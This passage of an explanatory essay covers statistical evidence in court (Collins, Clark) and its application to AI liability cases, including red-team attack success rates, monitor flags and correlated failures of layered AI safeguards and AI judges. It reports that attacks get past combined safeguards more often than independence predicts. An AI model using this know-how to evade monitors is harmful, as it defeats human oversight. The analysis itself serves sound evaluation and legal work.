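# Probability in Court and Evidence About AI Failures: Lessons from Collins, Adams and Clark

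## The figures, the legal questions and the probability that connects them

Statistical evidence is evidence whose strength depends on a count, a rate or a probability. It comes up in cases about DNA matches, drugs, hiring and pollution, and courts have often misread it. In *People v. Collins*, a California prosecutor multiplied probabilities that nobody had measured. An English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two sons after a paediatrician testified that two natural deaths in one family are rare. In *R v Adams*, the English Court of Appeal objected to jurors using a formula to weigh a DNA match.

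Lawsuits over artificial intelligence are bringing new numbers into court. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), on a petition to coordinate the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, lists suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco against OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT guided people to suicide or self-harm. By August 2026 a judge had approved their lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). For help with the technical side, judges can consult the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (2025), a handbook produced jointly with the US National Academies. It has a chapter on statistics and one on AI, Baker and Hobart's *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

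Suppose a jury hears that an AI system gives a dangerous answer 3 times in 10,000. That rate describes many conversations, but the jurors must decide whether the system caused one person's injury and whether the company should pay. To use the rate in reaching a verdict, they need to know how it was produced, which legal question it bears on, and a little probability.

### A fictional case and its four kinds of figure

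This case and its numbers are fictional. A company runs an AI medication assistant that answers questions about doses. Users have 2 million dosing conversations with it a year. Before release, it gave no dangerous answers to 500 test prompts. Red-teamers, people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, got dangerous answers in 120 of 200 adversarial conversations. In an audit, pharmacists checked the answers in 40,000 live conversations and found 12 dangerous ones. A user then suffers an overdose and sues.

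As percentages the three results are 0%, 60% and 0.03%. All three can be correct, because each has a different denominator.

The 500 prompts are an evaluation, which is a planned test that yields a score or rate on a defined set of tasks or prompts. When developers share such a set to compare systems, they call it a benchmark. The testers collect the prompts, run the system on each one and decide which outputs pass. They may use an answer key, a human expert or an automated grader, which is a program (often another AI model) that judges whether an output counts as a failure. The benchmark score is usually the share of outputs that passed. A tester can change it by choosing easier prompts, running each prompt once instead of ten times, or setting a more lenient grader. Here the company got a clean result, meaning that the test showed no failures. Advocates who meet such a result could start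 with a warning in *Statistics and probability for advocates* (2019), from the Royal Statistical Society and the Inns of Court College of Advocacy, that data on ponytails will not help anyone determine how many people have long hair. Test prompts are easier to count than real conversations, but they may not resemble them.

A red-team test measures the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the unwanted behaviour. The testers (or programs working for them) disguise a request, invent a context, or keep pushing after a refusal. When one trick works, they tend to use it again. The 60% in the fictional case therefore depends on the red-teamers' skill and persistence. It shows that the assistant can give a dangerous answer, but it does not estimate how often an ordinary patient gets one.

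Monitoring software scans live conversations and flags those that contain certain words or that a classifier scores above a threshold the company chooses. A person may or may not review the flagged conversations. Each flag marks only a suspected failure, and lowering the threshold raises the number of flags even if the assistant's behavior hasn't changed. The monitor will also miss some failures.

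The failure rate in use is failures divided by opportunities to fail, with both counts defined. Complaints undercount failures, since many users never notice an error or never report it. An audit is better because qualified people check every conversation in a sample of live ones, including those that nobody complained about. In the fictional case, a failure is a dangerous answer, an opportunity is a dosing conversation, and the rate is 12 in 40,000, or 3 in 10,000. If that rate holds for all 2 million conversations, the assistant gives about 600 dangerous answers a year. Kaye and Stern (2025), in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, allow an inference from a sample to a whole population only when the sample is representative, and they regard a study's design as the most important determinant of its quality. A lawyer should therefore first ask how the auditors picked their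 40,000 conversations.

### What the court has to decide

A product injury claim usually raises several legal questions, and a number that is strong evidence on one can be nearly useless on another.

General causation is whether a product can cause this kind of harm at all. For disease, *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) frames this as whether the agent is capable of causing the disease. Specific causation is whether the product caused this claimant's harm. Courts mostly use the but-for test for this, which *Scientific Evidence of Factual Causation* (Gold, Green and Sanders, 2016) explains. Under the test, an act did not cause the harm if the harm would have happened anyway, though the law makes an exception where two acts would each have been enough on their own. The act must be necessary for the harm, but it need not be sufficient or the only cause. A dangerous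 answer could be a cause of the overdose even though the user also misread the label on the bottle.

Gold and colleagues also want the question to name both the conduct and the harm before anyone tries to answer it. In the medication case, this separates two links. The first is whether the user would have taken this dose if the assistant had not suggested it. The second is whether the assistant would have suggested it if the company had acted properly, for example by fixing a fault it knew about. A claimant can prove the first link and still lose on the second.

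To decide whether a product's design is defective, American courts commonly ask whether it was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect, or whether the maker could have adopted a safer design at reasonable cost. Inadequate warnings can also make a product defective. Statistics can help establish defect as well as causation. The Royal Statistical Society and the Inns of Court College of Advocacy cite *XYZ v Schering Health Care*, an English case from 2002, as an example of using epidemiology to decide whether a product was defective. But a court can conclude little about a design from a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 without knowing the rate for a feasible alternative.

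Negligence concerns whether the company took reasonable care in building, testing, releasing and monitoring the system. A closely related question is notice, meaning what the company knew, or should have known, about a danger before the harm. The notice has to concern the specific danger at issue. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, declined to halt a wrongful death suit against OpenAI in favour of the coordinated state cases. He reasoned that failure-to-warn claims depend on the specific risks a defendant knew of, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. For notice, the 120 red-team successes may matter more than the audit, provided that the company had the results before the overdose, because they concern dangerous doses in particular.

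Damages are the money the claimant recovers, and causation limits them too. Gold and colleagues imagine a man whose genes would have given him cancer at 40 but who develops it at 35 because of a carcinogen. The polluter caused him to fall ill five years earlier, which greatly affects the award. Failure rates seldom help to set damages, which depend mostly on medical evidence about what the overdose did to the patient.

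### Who decides, and how sure they must be

In an American jury trial, the judge decides whether the jurors may hear a figure, and the jurors decide how much weight to give it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Standard Closing Jury Instructions Civil* (2024) leave the weight of any evidence to the jury. Where a judge sits without a jury, as in most English civil trials, the judge decides both. Kaye and Stern expect a suitably designed statistical study on a relevant issue to be generally admissible, and they observe that the main dispute is often over its weight.

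Expert witnesses explain the figure and how far it can be trusted. One way they can overreach is by testifying to statistics they do not understand. In *State v. Garrison*, an Arizona murder case, a dentist put the probability of two sets of teeth being identical at about eight in one million. He knew that a computer had produced the number, but he did not know the formula behind it. Kaye and Stern conclude from such cases that someone trained in a piece of software may be qualified to operate it and report its output without being qualified to explain the research that validated it. This distinction fits AI testing rather well, since an engineer who ran an automated grader over 500 prompts could describe the run and still be the wrong witness on whether the grader recognises a dangerous dose.

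The other way is to answer the jury's question for it, by stating a probability for a disputed proposition such as guilt. An expert who does this may encroach on the fact finder's role, a danger that the University of Dundee's *4.16 Probabilities for propositions* connects with one of the fallacies described below. It is safer for the expert to say how probable the evidence would be if one side's account were true, and how probable it would be if the other side's were.

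The burden of proof determines who must persuade the court and how convincing their case must be. In an American civil case, the claimant normally carries the burden, and the standard is the preponderance of the evidence. The Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof* defines this as "more probably true than not true", and English lawyers call it "the balance of probabilities". Both mean a probability above 50%. A criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a far higher standard for which courts have no agreed number.

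The 50% applies to the proposition in dispute, not to the failure rate. A system that fails 3 times in 10,000 may very probably have caused a particular injury, if the rest of the evidence points that way. A high rate is usually not enough by itself to win a case. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, describe a person struck by a bus of unknown ownership on a route where one company runs 90% of the buses. They report that courts, with a few exceptions, reject such "naked statistical evidence".

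### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another, and the order matters. For example, Dawid (2004) notes in *Statistics and the Law* that the probability of having spots if you have measles is close to 1, but the probability of having measles if you have spots is much smaller, because many other things cause spots.

The Royal Statistical Society and Inns of Court College of Advocacy illustrate the same idea with whole numbers. In their example, one person in a population of 10,000 has committed a crime and left a bloodstain, and 1 person in 1,000 has the antigens found in the blood.

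| | Blood matches | Blood does not match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Innocent | 9 | 9,990 | 9,999 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

In the row of innocent people, nine out of 9,999 match, so the probability of a match given innocence is about 0.0009. In the column of people who match, nine out of 10 are innocent, so the probability of innocence given a match is 0.9. Both calculations use the same nine people, but the answers differ by a factor of about a thousand.

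The gap comes from the base rate, which is how common something is before anyone considers the evidence in the particular case. Here the base rate of guilt is 1 in 10,000. Bayes' rule combines it with the evidence, and the arithmetic is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds of guilt are 1 to 9,999. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the rival explanation. The guilty person is certain to match, and an innocent person matches with probability 9/9,999, so the ratio is 1 ÷ (9/9,999), or 1,111. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 1 to 9, which is a probability of 1 in 10, as in the table.

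So the blood evidence multiplied the odds of guilt by about 1,100, and guilt is still improbable. This is consistent because the likelihood ratio measures how far the evidence should move an opinion, and where the opinion ends up also depends on where it began. Kaye and Stern give the example of a defendant who shares type A blood, found in 42% of the population, with a crime stain. A juror who began with an even chance that the defendant was the source should move to 70%, while one who began with odds of 1 to 10 should move only to 19%.

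Both halves of the ratio are necessary, but people tend to look for only one. Thompson and Schumann recount an experiment by Ruth Beyth-Marom and Baruch Fischhoff in which subjects learned that a man belonged to the "Bears Club" and had to judge whether he was a professor or a business executive. Most wanted to know what share of professors were Bears. Only half wanted to know the share of executives, though it matters just as much. The right frequency also depends on the rival explanation. A figure of 1 in 1,000 is right for an innocent stranger picked at random, but it may be quite wrong for the culprit's brother.

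Some people criticise the use of Bayes' rule in trials because the prior odds are usually a matter of judgement, and frequentist statisticians, who treat probabilities as long-run frequencies, do not accept degrees of belief as probabilities. The likelihood ratio is less contentious. Dawid maintains that all schools of statistics accept it as the measure of how strongly a piece of evidence supports one hypothesis over another.

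Monitoring flags have the same structure as medical tests, and a low base rate misleads people most when they interpret test results. If 10 of 1,000 people have a disease, a test that catches 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy will flag 8 sick people and 99 healthy ones, so only about 7% of those flagged are ill. Doctors who faced this problem often put this figure at 80%, according to the Royal Statistical Society and Inns of Court College of Advocacy. A monitor with the same error rates, run over the 40,000 audited conversations, would flag about 10 of the 12 dangerous answers and about 4,000 harmless ones. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 8 in both examples (80% divided by 10%), but a much smaller share of the monitor's flags would be correct because dangerous answers are much rarer than the disease.

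### The prosecutor's fallacy and the defence fallacy

The prosecutor's fallacy is treating the probability of the evidence if the accused is innocent as the probability that the accused is innocent. Thompson and Schumann named it after a conversation with an experienced deputy district attorney. He reasoned that when a defendant shared a culprit's blood type, and 10% of people had that type, an innocent defendant had a 10% chance of matching, so the defendant was 90% likely to be guilty. Thompson and Schumann applied the same reasoning to briefcases. Suppose all lawyers own one and so does a tenth of the general population. A man with a briefcase is not therefore 90% likely to be a lawyer, because people who are not lawyers vastly outnumber lawyers. If the other evidence had put the defendant's probability of guilt at 20%, the blood match should have raised it to 71%, because a match is 10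 times as likely if the defendant is guilty, which turns prior odds of 1 to 4 into 10 to 4.

A single question can lead an expert into this error. In the English rape case *R v Doheny*, an expert put the chance of finding the culprit's combination of DNA bands and blood groups at about 1 in 40 million. The prosecutor then asked for the likelihood of it being anybody other than Alan Doheny, and the expert gave the same number. He had used a figure for how rare the profile was as the probability that someone else had left the stain. The Court of Appeal allowed Doheny's appeal and held that nobody should ask an expert for an opinion on the likelihood that the defendant left the stain.

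The defence fallacy is treating evidence as worthless because many people would match it, even though it greatly reduces the number of possible culprits. If 1% of a city of a million people share the culprit's blood type, a defence lawyer may point out that 10,000 residents match and conclude that the match means nothing. But the blood type excludes the other 990,000, and hardly any of the 10,000 are suspects for any other reason. In the table above, 9 of the 10 matching people are indeed innocent, but the fallacy is to use that fact to dismiss other evidence, such as a witness, motive or alibi, that could distinguish between the ten.

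Either side can make either mistake. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) notes that defence attorneys have used the prosecutor's fallacy to argue for innocence. Ordinary people also make both mistakes. Thompson and Schumann gave 144 students a robbery case in which the suspect's hair was indistinguishable from a hair found in the robber's ski mask. The same would be true of 2% of people. Nineteen students put the probability of guilt at exactly 98%, and 18 did not change their estimate after hearing about the hair. Some of the 19 may have reached 98% through other reasoning, so the count is rough, but the two groups together make up about a quarter of the students.

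In the medication case, the claimant's expert might testify that a patient who received safe advice is very unlikely to overdose, then commit the prosecutor's fallacy by concluding that this patient, who overdosed, is very unlikely to have received safe advice. The fallacy can thus occur in a civil suit too. The company's lawyer might commit the defence fallacy by dismissing a flag on the user's conversation because the monitor also flags thousands of harmless ones. With the error rates used above, a flag still multiplies the odds of a dangerous answer by 8.

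The company would also be misusing the audit if it argued that dangerous answers are so rare that this user almost certainly did not get one, because 3 in 10,000 is only the base rate. If the audited conversations are typical, the odds that a given dosing conversation contained a dangerous answer start at 3 to 9,997, or about 1 to 3,300, and the evidence about this user then multiplies them. A saved transcript containing the wrong dose would settle whether the user got a dangerous answer, however rare such answers are. Without a transcript, the jurors still have the overdose, which would bring the odds above even only if it were more than about 3,300 times as probable after a dangerous answer as after a safe one. That ratio depends partly on how often people overdose on this drug without bad advice from anyone, which none of the company's three sources (the test prompts, the red-team test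 and the audit) measured.

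## Checking the inputs and the multiplication: People v. Collins

A lawyer may be tempted to make up a figure when a case needs one that nobody has measured. A Los Angeles prosecutor did this in 1964, and the Supreme Court of California explained what was wrong with the result in *People v. Collins* (1968).

### The robbery and the six numbers

On 18 June 1964, Juanita Brooks was walking home along an alley in San Pedro when someone pushed her to the ground. Her purse was gone, and she saw a young woman with blondish hair running away. John Bass, who was at the end of the alley, saw a white woman with a dark blonde ponytail run out and get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and a moustache. Police later arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, an interracial couple with a yellow Lincoln. Janet wore her blonde hair in a ponytail.

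The identification was weak. Brooks could not identify Janet and had never seen Malcolm. Bass picked out Malcolm in court, but he had been unsure at an earlier police line-up, when Malcolm had no beard. So the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor from a state college to explain the product rule. A die shows a two with probability 1/6, so it shows two twos in a row with probability 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/36. The prosecutor then proposed a probability for each trait of the robbers, which Fairley and Mosteller (1974), in *A Conversation About Collins*, set out as a table:

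| Trait | Assumed probability |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1/10 |
| Man with moustache | 1/4 |
| Woman with ponytail | 1/10 |
| Woman with blonde hair | 1/3 |
| Black man with beard | 1/10 |
| Interracial couple in car | 1/1,000 |
| All six multiplied | 1/12,000,000 |

He called these estimates conservative and said the real chance of anyone else matching in every respect was "something like one in a billion". The jury convicted both defendants after about eight hours and five ballots. Malcolm appealed, and the court reversed his conviction with one justice dissenting.

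### What was wrong with the calculation

The court found no evidence for any of the six inputs. The instructor had testified that he could not give a probability for a car being yellow, so the prosecutor supplied that number and the other five himself. He also invited the jurors to substitute their own. The court doubted that anyone could collect the right data, because nobody could list the cars and people that might have been in the alley. Fairley and Mosteller were more hopeful, and suggested counting the people who passed nearby corners at about 11:30 in the morning and asking the motor vehicle registrar what fraction of cars were yellow. Such a survey might only have placed the answer somewhere between, say, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, but the court could then have examined how the prosecution arrived at that range.

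The multiplication was wrong too, because it assumed that the six traits were independent, meaning that having one does not change the probability of having another. Nobody had shown this. The court pointed out that most bearded men may also have moustaches. If all of them did, the moustache would add no information once a witness had mentioned the beard, and removing its factor of 1/4 would change 1 in 12 million to 1 in 3 million. The last trait, being an interracial couple in a car, overlaps even more with the others, since a Black man and a blonde woman in the same car are very likely to be one. Removing only that factor gives 1 in 12,000. The Royal Statistical Society and Inns of Court College of Advocacy warn that many pairs of outcomes look independent but are not. The paediatrician at Sally Clark's trial also assumed independence when he squared the rate of a single cot death.

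There is a version of the product rule for dependent events:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Fairley and Mosteller think the prosecutor may have been trying to multiply conditional probabilities. He could have started with the 1 couple in 1,000 that is interracial, then asked what share of those couples include a Black man with a beard, then what share of the remaining couples include a blonde woman, and so on. If 1/10, 1/3 and the others were the right shares at each step, the product of 1 in 12 million would be valid, but he had measured none of them.

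The calculation also assumed that the robbers had all six traits. Brooks could not say whether the woman had a ponytail. The court added that the driver might have worn a false beard, or that the woman might have been a light-skinned Black woman with bleached hair. It was also disputed whether Malcolm had a beard that day. He said he had shaved it off on 2 June, but according to other testimony he had one on 19 June. Mistakes like these are far more common than 1 in 12 million. Even a 1% chance that Bass got one trait wrong is 120,000 times as large as that figure.

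Finally, the prosecutor committed the prosecutor's fallacy. He wanted the jury to infer that the Collinses had only one chance in 12 million of being innocent, but at best he had estimated how rarely a random couple would fit the description. The jury had to decide which of the couples who fitted it had robbed Brooks, and the calculation gave them no way to choose among those couples.

### The court's own calculation

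In an appendix, the court accepted the figure of 1 in 12 million for the sake of argument and asked how likely it was that a second couple matched. Let p be the probability that a random couple has all the traits, and N the number of couples who could have been there. Then

- the chance that at least one couple matches is 1 − (1 − p)^N
- the chance that exactly one matches is N × p × (1 − p)^(N − 1)

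The court subtracted the chance that exactly one couple matches from the chance that at least one does, which gives the chance that two or more match. The witnesses had seen one such couple, so the court then divided the result by the chance of at least one.

Suppose that N is also 12 million. There is then one matching couple on average, but the probability of none is 36.8%, of exactly one 36.8%, and of two or more 26.4%. At least one couple matches in 63.2% of cases, so if one couple matches, the probability that another does too is 26.4 ÷ 63.2, or about 42%. (The court gave approximately 41%.) Even if the prosecutor's number was right, there was a large chance that another couple fitted the description equally well.

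This result depends heavily on N, which the court said nobody could determine. Fairley and Mosteller repeated the calculation with 250,000 couples and got only about a 1% chance of another matching couple. When they also made the traits more common, at 1 in 25,000, the odds became about 2,200 to 1 in favor of another match. The 42% is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for San Pedro. It is also not the probability that the Collinses were innocent, because they could have been guilty even if a second couple existed. But it shows that a lawyer who hears "1 in 12 million" should ask how many chances there were for a match.

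### What the court did not forbid

The court saw no inherent conflict between mathematics and law, and it did not ban mathematics from trials. It declined to rule on the proper uses of mathematical techniques but required courts to examine them critically, especially in criminal cases.

Three decades later the same court, the Supreme Court of California, accepted the product rule for DNA evidence in *People v. Soto* (1999). A laboratory had compared a defendant's DNA with a stain at four places in the genome and multiplied the frequencies of the matching features to get 1 in 189 million. This time the prosecution had evidence for both the inputs and the multiplication. The frequencies came from a database of DNA profiles from over 1,200 people, and a population geneticist had tested whether the features were independent. The preliminary hearing included 11 days of testimony on the method.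 Defence experts still objected that ethnic subgroups might make the features dependent. One preferred to count whole profiles in the database. The relevant part held about 250 people and he assumed that none matched, so his method would have given about 1 in 250. Nearly all of the gap between 1 in 250 and 1 in 189 million comes from multiplying. The court allowed the multiplication because population geneticists generally accepted the method.

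### Three filters and one in a million

AI developers use the product rule when they put several safeguards around a system, an approach called defence in depth. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), both Google DeepMind and OpenAI appeal to defence in depth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that if the safeguards fail independently, the chance that all of them miss an attack is the product of their miss rates.

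Suppose a developer has three filters, and each misses 1 in 100 dangerous messages. Its expert testifies that all three will miss only 1 in a million. Now suppose that 1 dangerous message in 1,000 is of a hard kind, perhaps because it is in an unusual language, and that each filter misses 90% of those. To keep its overall miss rate at 1 in 100, each filter must miss about 0.91% of the others. Even if the filters err independently within each kind, a million dangerous messages would fare as follows:

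| | Hard messages | Other messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous messages | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Get past the first filter | 900 | 9,100 | 10,000 |
| Get past the first two | 810 | 83 | 893 |
| Get past all three | 729 | 1 | 730 |

The joint miss rate is 730 in a million, or about 1 in 1,370. The second filter looks excellent when tested alone, but it misses 9% of the messages that the first missed, and the third misses 82% of those that get past both. The product rule for dependent events requires these conditional rates, which a developer can measure only by running the filters on the same messages.

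If it has just the three separate rates, the expert can safely say that the joint rate is no higher than 1 in 100, since all three filters cannot miss more than any one of them does. Any lower figure needs evidence about how their failures overlap. For rare failures, even a slight overlap matters. If two filters each miss a share p of messages, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

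joint miss rate = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If each filter misses 1 in 100 cases and their misses are uncorrelated, the two together miss 1 in 10,000. A correlation of only 0.1 raises that to about 1 in 920.

### Measurements of shared failures

Programmers ran into this problem long before chatbots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The paper attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes in the same hard places.

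AI models also tend to fail on the same prompts. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), seven models answered about 6,000 prompts and gave harmful responses 3.7% of the time. At least one model failed on 509 of the prompts, and all seven failed on 18. If the failures had been independent, at least one model would have failed on roughly 1,400 prompts, and almost certainly there would have been no prompt on which all seven failed.

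Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, directly measured how often safeguards miss the same dangerous actions. The test used 560 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. Two AI models acted as judges, reading each action and deciding whether to allow it. Each judge missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. A filter made of fixed rules missed 13.4% alone, but only 1.3% got past both the filter and an AI judge, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. This suggests that safeguards should work in different ways, although Yang could not establish that even this pair was independent. The test also did not include an attacker, who would look for actions that get past all the safeguards.

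Yang also found that improving a filter does not necessarily improve the whole system. Extra rules cut the rule filter's own miss rate by a fifth, but caught nothing that any group of three AI judges had let through. A company could truthfully report only the filter's new score even though the system was no safer on those tests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did include attackers. They tested seven safeguards on two older open models and found that the safeguards did not fail independently. In every comparison precise enough to tell, attacks beat the combined safeguards more often than estimated from each safeguard's separate failure rate. One safeguard provided most of the protection. It cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 74% to 3%, but 19% of another kind still succeeded.

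Automated graders can also make the same errors as each other, so a company gains less than it might expect from having several of them agree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models to judge how pairs of sentences relate. Together, the models provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

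Researchers disagree about why failures overlap. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the difficulty of the requests accounted for 71% of the correlation between most pairs of safeguards. Kohli found that difficulty, measured by how much human annotators disagreed, explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. A court can reject an unsupported multiplication without settling this, because the joint rate is higher than the product in either case. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) still lists as a key unanswered question whether the protections around AI agents fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

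The other checks from *Collins* also apply to the filters. One is to ask where the 1 in 100 came from. Yang's rule filter missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two collections that its developers had used to improve it, but 53% in a third that covered unfamiliar situations. Another is to ask what counts as a miss. One of Yang's AI judges often referred actions to a human. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they did not, so the right figure depends on whether a human was really there to review them. It also matters how many chances the filters had to fail. If users send 5 million dangerous messages, about five get past all the filters at the advertised rate, and about 3,650 at the rate in the table.

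### From one conversation to hundreds

The product rule also shows how a small risk per conversation can become a much larger risk per user. In the medication case, the audit found dangerous answers in 3 of every 10,000 conversations. A patient who consults the assistant almost daily might have 300 conversations in a year. If the conversations are independent and equally risky, the chance that all 300 are safe is 0.9997^300, or 91.4%, so the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 8.6%. The court used the same formula to calculate the chance of at least one matching couple.

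The company can quote 0.03% per conversation and the claimant 9% per heavy user per year, both from the same audit. Real reports contain similar pairs of figures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's work with people in distress. heise online's *ChatGPT* gives OpenAI's estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. These figures describe users, not failures by ChatGPT.

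The conversations may not be independent either, but here the simple calculation does not understate the average risk. *TRACE* (2026) uses the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. For 300 conversations with an average failure rate of 3 in 10,000, that sum is 9%. This upper limit holds whether or not the conversations are independent, provided that the audited rate is the right average for these users.

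However, the average may describe hardly anyone. Suppose that every patient has 300 conversations a year, and that all the dangerous answers go to the 1% of patients who take an unusual combination of drugs. The overall rate is still 3 in 10,000, but these patients face a 3% risk per conversation and are almost certain to get a dangerous answer within the year, while the other patients face no risk. A claimant who takes that combination should therefore reject the 9% as too low, and the company should reject it as too high for any other claimant.

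There are good reasons to expect such clustering. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), conversations about physical health made up under 6% of the sample, but software flagged 68.8% of the turns in them as risky. Risk can also change within a conversation. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) simulated 810 mental-health conversations with chatbots and found that concerning behaviour generally increased as the conversations went on, although in some it later declined. An audit made up mostly of short chats could therefore understate the risk to someone who talks to the assistant for hours. When a chatbot has memory, information from one session can also shape the next, as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points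 out. A mistake in one session may therefore make the same mistake more likely in a later one.

The company could avoid these assumptions by sampling patients instead of conversations. Pharmacists would check a year of each sampled patient's dosing conversations and calculate the share of patients who received at least one dangerous answer. They could then report that share separately for frequent users and for people taking particular drugs.

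## Comparing rival explanations: the Sally Clark case

In *Collins*, everyone agreed that Juanita Brooks had been robbed, and the prosecutor used probability to argue who did it. At Sally Clark's trial, the dispute was whether a crime had happened at all. Two of her babies had died, and every possible explanation was rare, but the jury heard a probability for only one of them.

### Two deaths and a squared number

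Clark was a solicitor who lived in Cheshire with her husband. Their first son, Christopher, died in December 1996, aged 11 weeks, and the pathologist, Alan Williams, attributed the death to a respiratory infection. Their second son, Harry, died in January 1998, aged eight weeks. Williams found injuries that he thought were caused by shaking. He then reconsidered Christopher's death and concluded that it was also unnatural, with signs of smothering.

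Lord Justice Kay (2003), in *Clark, R v*, noted that nobody had seen suspicious injuries while the boys were alive, so any finding of guilt had to rest on the medical evidence. The doctors disagreed about that evidence, and even one of the prosecution's experts would have recorded the cause of Harry's death as unascertained.

Roy Meadow, a professor of paediatrics, gave the jury a number. It came from CESDI, a government-funded study of sudden infant deaths. Doctors call such a death a cot death, or sudden infant death syndrome, when a full investigation fails to explain it. The researchers had tabulated the risk by the mother's age, whether anyone in the household smoked and whether anyone earned a wage. For families like the Clarks, with none of the risk factors, the rate was 1 in 8,543. Meadow told the jury to multiply that rate by itself:

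1/8,543 × 1/8,543 ≈ 1/73,000,000

He added that with some 700,000 births a year in Britain, this would happen by chance about once a century. He compared it to backing an 80-to-1 winner at the Grand National four years running.

The jurors saw the table of rates but not the surrounding text, where the researchers cautioned that they had not allowed for other factors that might run in families. Professor Berry, an editor of the study who testified for the defence, told the jury that squaring the rate was an oversimplification. The judge warned the jurors that "we do not convict people in these courts on statistics" but, according to Dawid, also said they might attach some significance to the figures. On 9 November 1999 the jury convicted Clark of both murders by 10 votes to 2.

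### Why the convictions fell

Clark's first appeal failed in October 2000. Dawid and a forensic scientist, Ian Evett, had written reports on the statistics for the defence, but the court declined to hear them in person. One judge remarked that it was "hardly rocket science". The court accepted that the figure of 1 in 73 million did not help in deciding whether two deaths that had already happened were natural. But it thought the prosecution had needed only the broad point that repeated cot deaths are very unusual, and it found the rest of the evidence overwhelming.

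A year later the Royal Statistical Society (2001) publicly protested that the figure had "no statistical basis". Its president repeated the complaint in a letter to the Lord Chancellor, the government minister responsible for the courts (Royal Statistical Society, 2002).

The second appeal succeeded less because of the statistics than because Clark's side had discovered laboratory results that neither set of lawyers knew about at the trial. On the day of Harry's post-mortem, Williams had sent samples for testing, and the laboratory found the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in several places, including the fluid around the brain and spine, which is normally sterile. Williams left this out of his statements. When the jurors asked whether there were blood tests for Harry, he answered without mentioning the results.

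At the appeal in January 2003, one expert testified that infection was the most likely cause of Harry's death, and another testified that the findings did not fit any infection he had ever seen. The court found them equally impressive but did not have to choose between them, because the question was whether the new evidence might have changed the jury's mind. It plainly might have, so the verdict on Harry was unsafe. The evidence about Christopher could not have supported a murder conviction by itself, so the court quashed both convictions. The prosecution did not ask for a retrial.

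Statistics were the second ground of appeal, and the judges heard only brief argument about them. Kay nevertheless wrote that the figure very probably made two such deaths seem much rarer than they are, and that the jury should never have heard it in that form. If the lawyers had argued the point fully, the court would "in all probability" have treated it as a separate reason to allow the appeal. An advocate who cites *Clark* as a ruling on probability overstates it, because the court decided the case on the undisclosed test results.

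### Independence

Meadow squared the rate, which assumes that the two deaths were independent. Brothers share genes and a home, so the Royal Statistical Society considered this unlikely and insisted on evidence for it. The philosopher Neven Sesardic (2007), in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?*, replied that independence is a medical question, and he quoted several specialists who believed that later siblings face little or no extra risk. Bereaved parents may also watch the next baby more closely, which would lower the risk. Sesardic is right that statisticians cannot settle the matter by thinking about genes. But Meadow offered the jury no evidence for independence, and the study he relied on included a warning about assuming it.

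Researchers still disagree about how much the risk rises. The Folbigg Inquiry's *Recurrence* (2019) is a review for an Australian inquiry into another mother's convictions, which a court has since quashed. It lists estimates from no increase to about ten times the usual risk. One British team estimated 5.7 times the usual risk, based on families in a programme that supports parents after a cot death. Other doctors re-examined the deaths that the team had classed as natural. They judged 43% probably natural and 13% probably unnatural, and could not decide about the rest.

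Any such average also overstates the risk of a second death for a family without the known risk factors, like the Clarks. High-risk households are overrepresented among families that have lost one baby to cot death, and they raise the average.

The Royal Statistical Society's letter pointed out a separate flaw in Meadow's remark that two cot deaths in one family would happen about once a century. His 1 in 73 million applied only to low-risk families, but he combined it with the 700,000 births a year in all families. The rate of cot death for all babies was 1 in 1,303. Squaring that gives about 1 in 1.7 million, so even by Meadow's own method, two cot deaths in one family would happen about once every two and a half years.

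Yet correcting the independence error alone would not have helped Clark much. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* recalculates the probability with a second death 4.3 times as likely as the first, and still gets only about 1 in 17 million. A juror who would convict on 1 in 73 million would probably also convict on 1 in 17 million.

### The rarity of double murder

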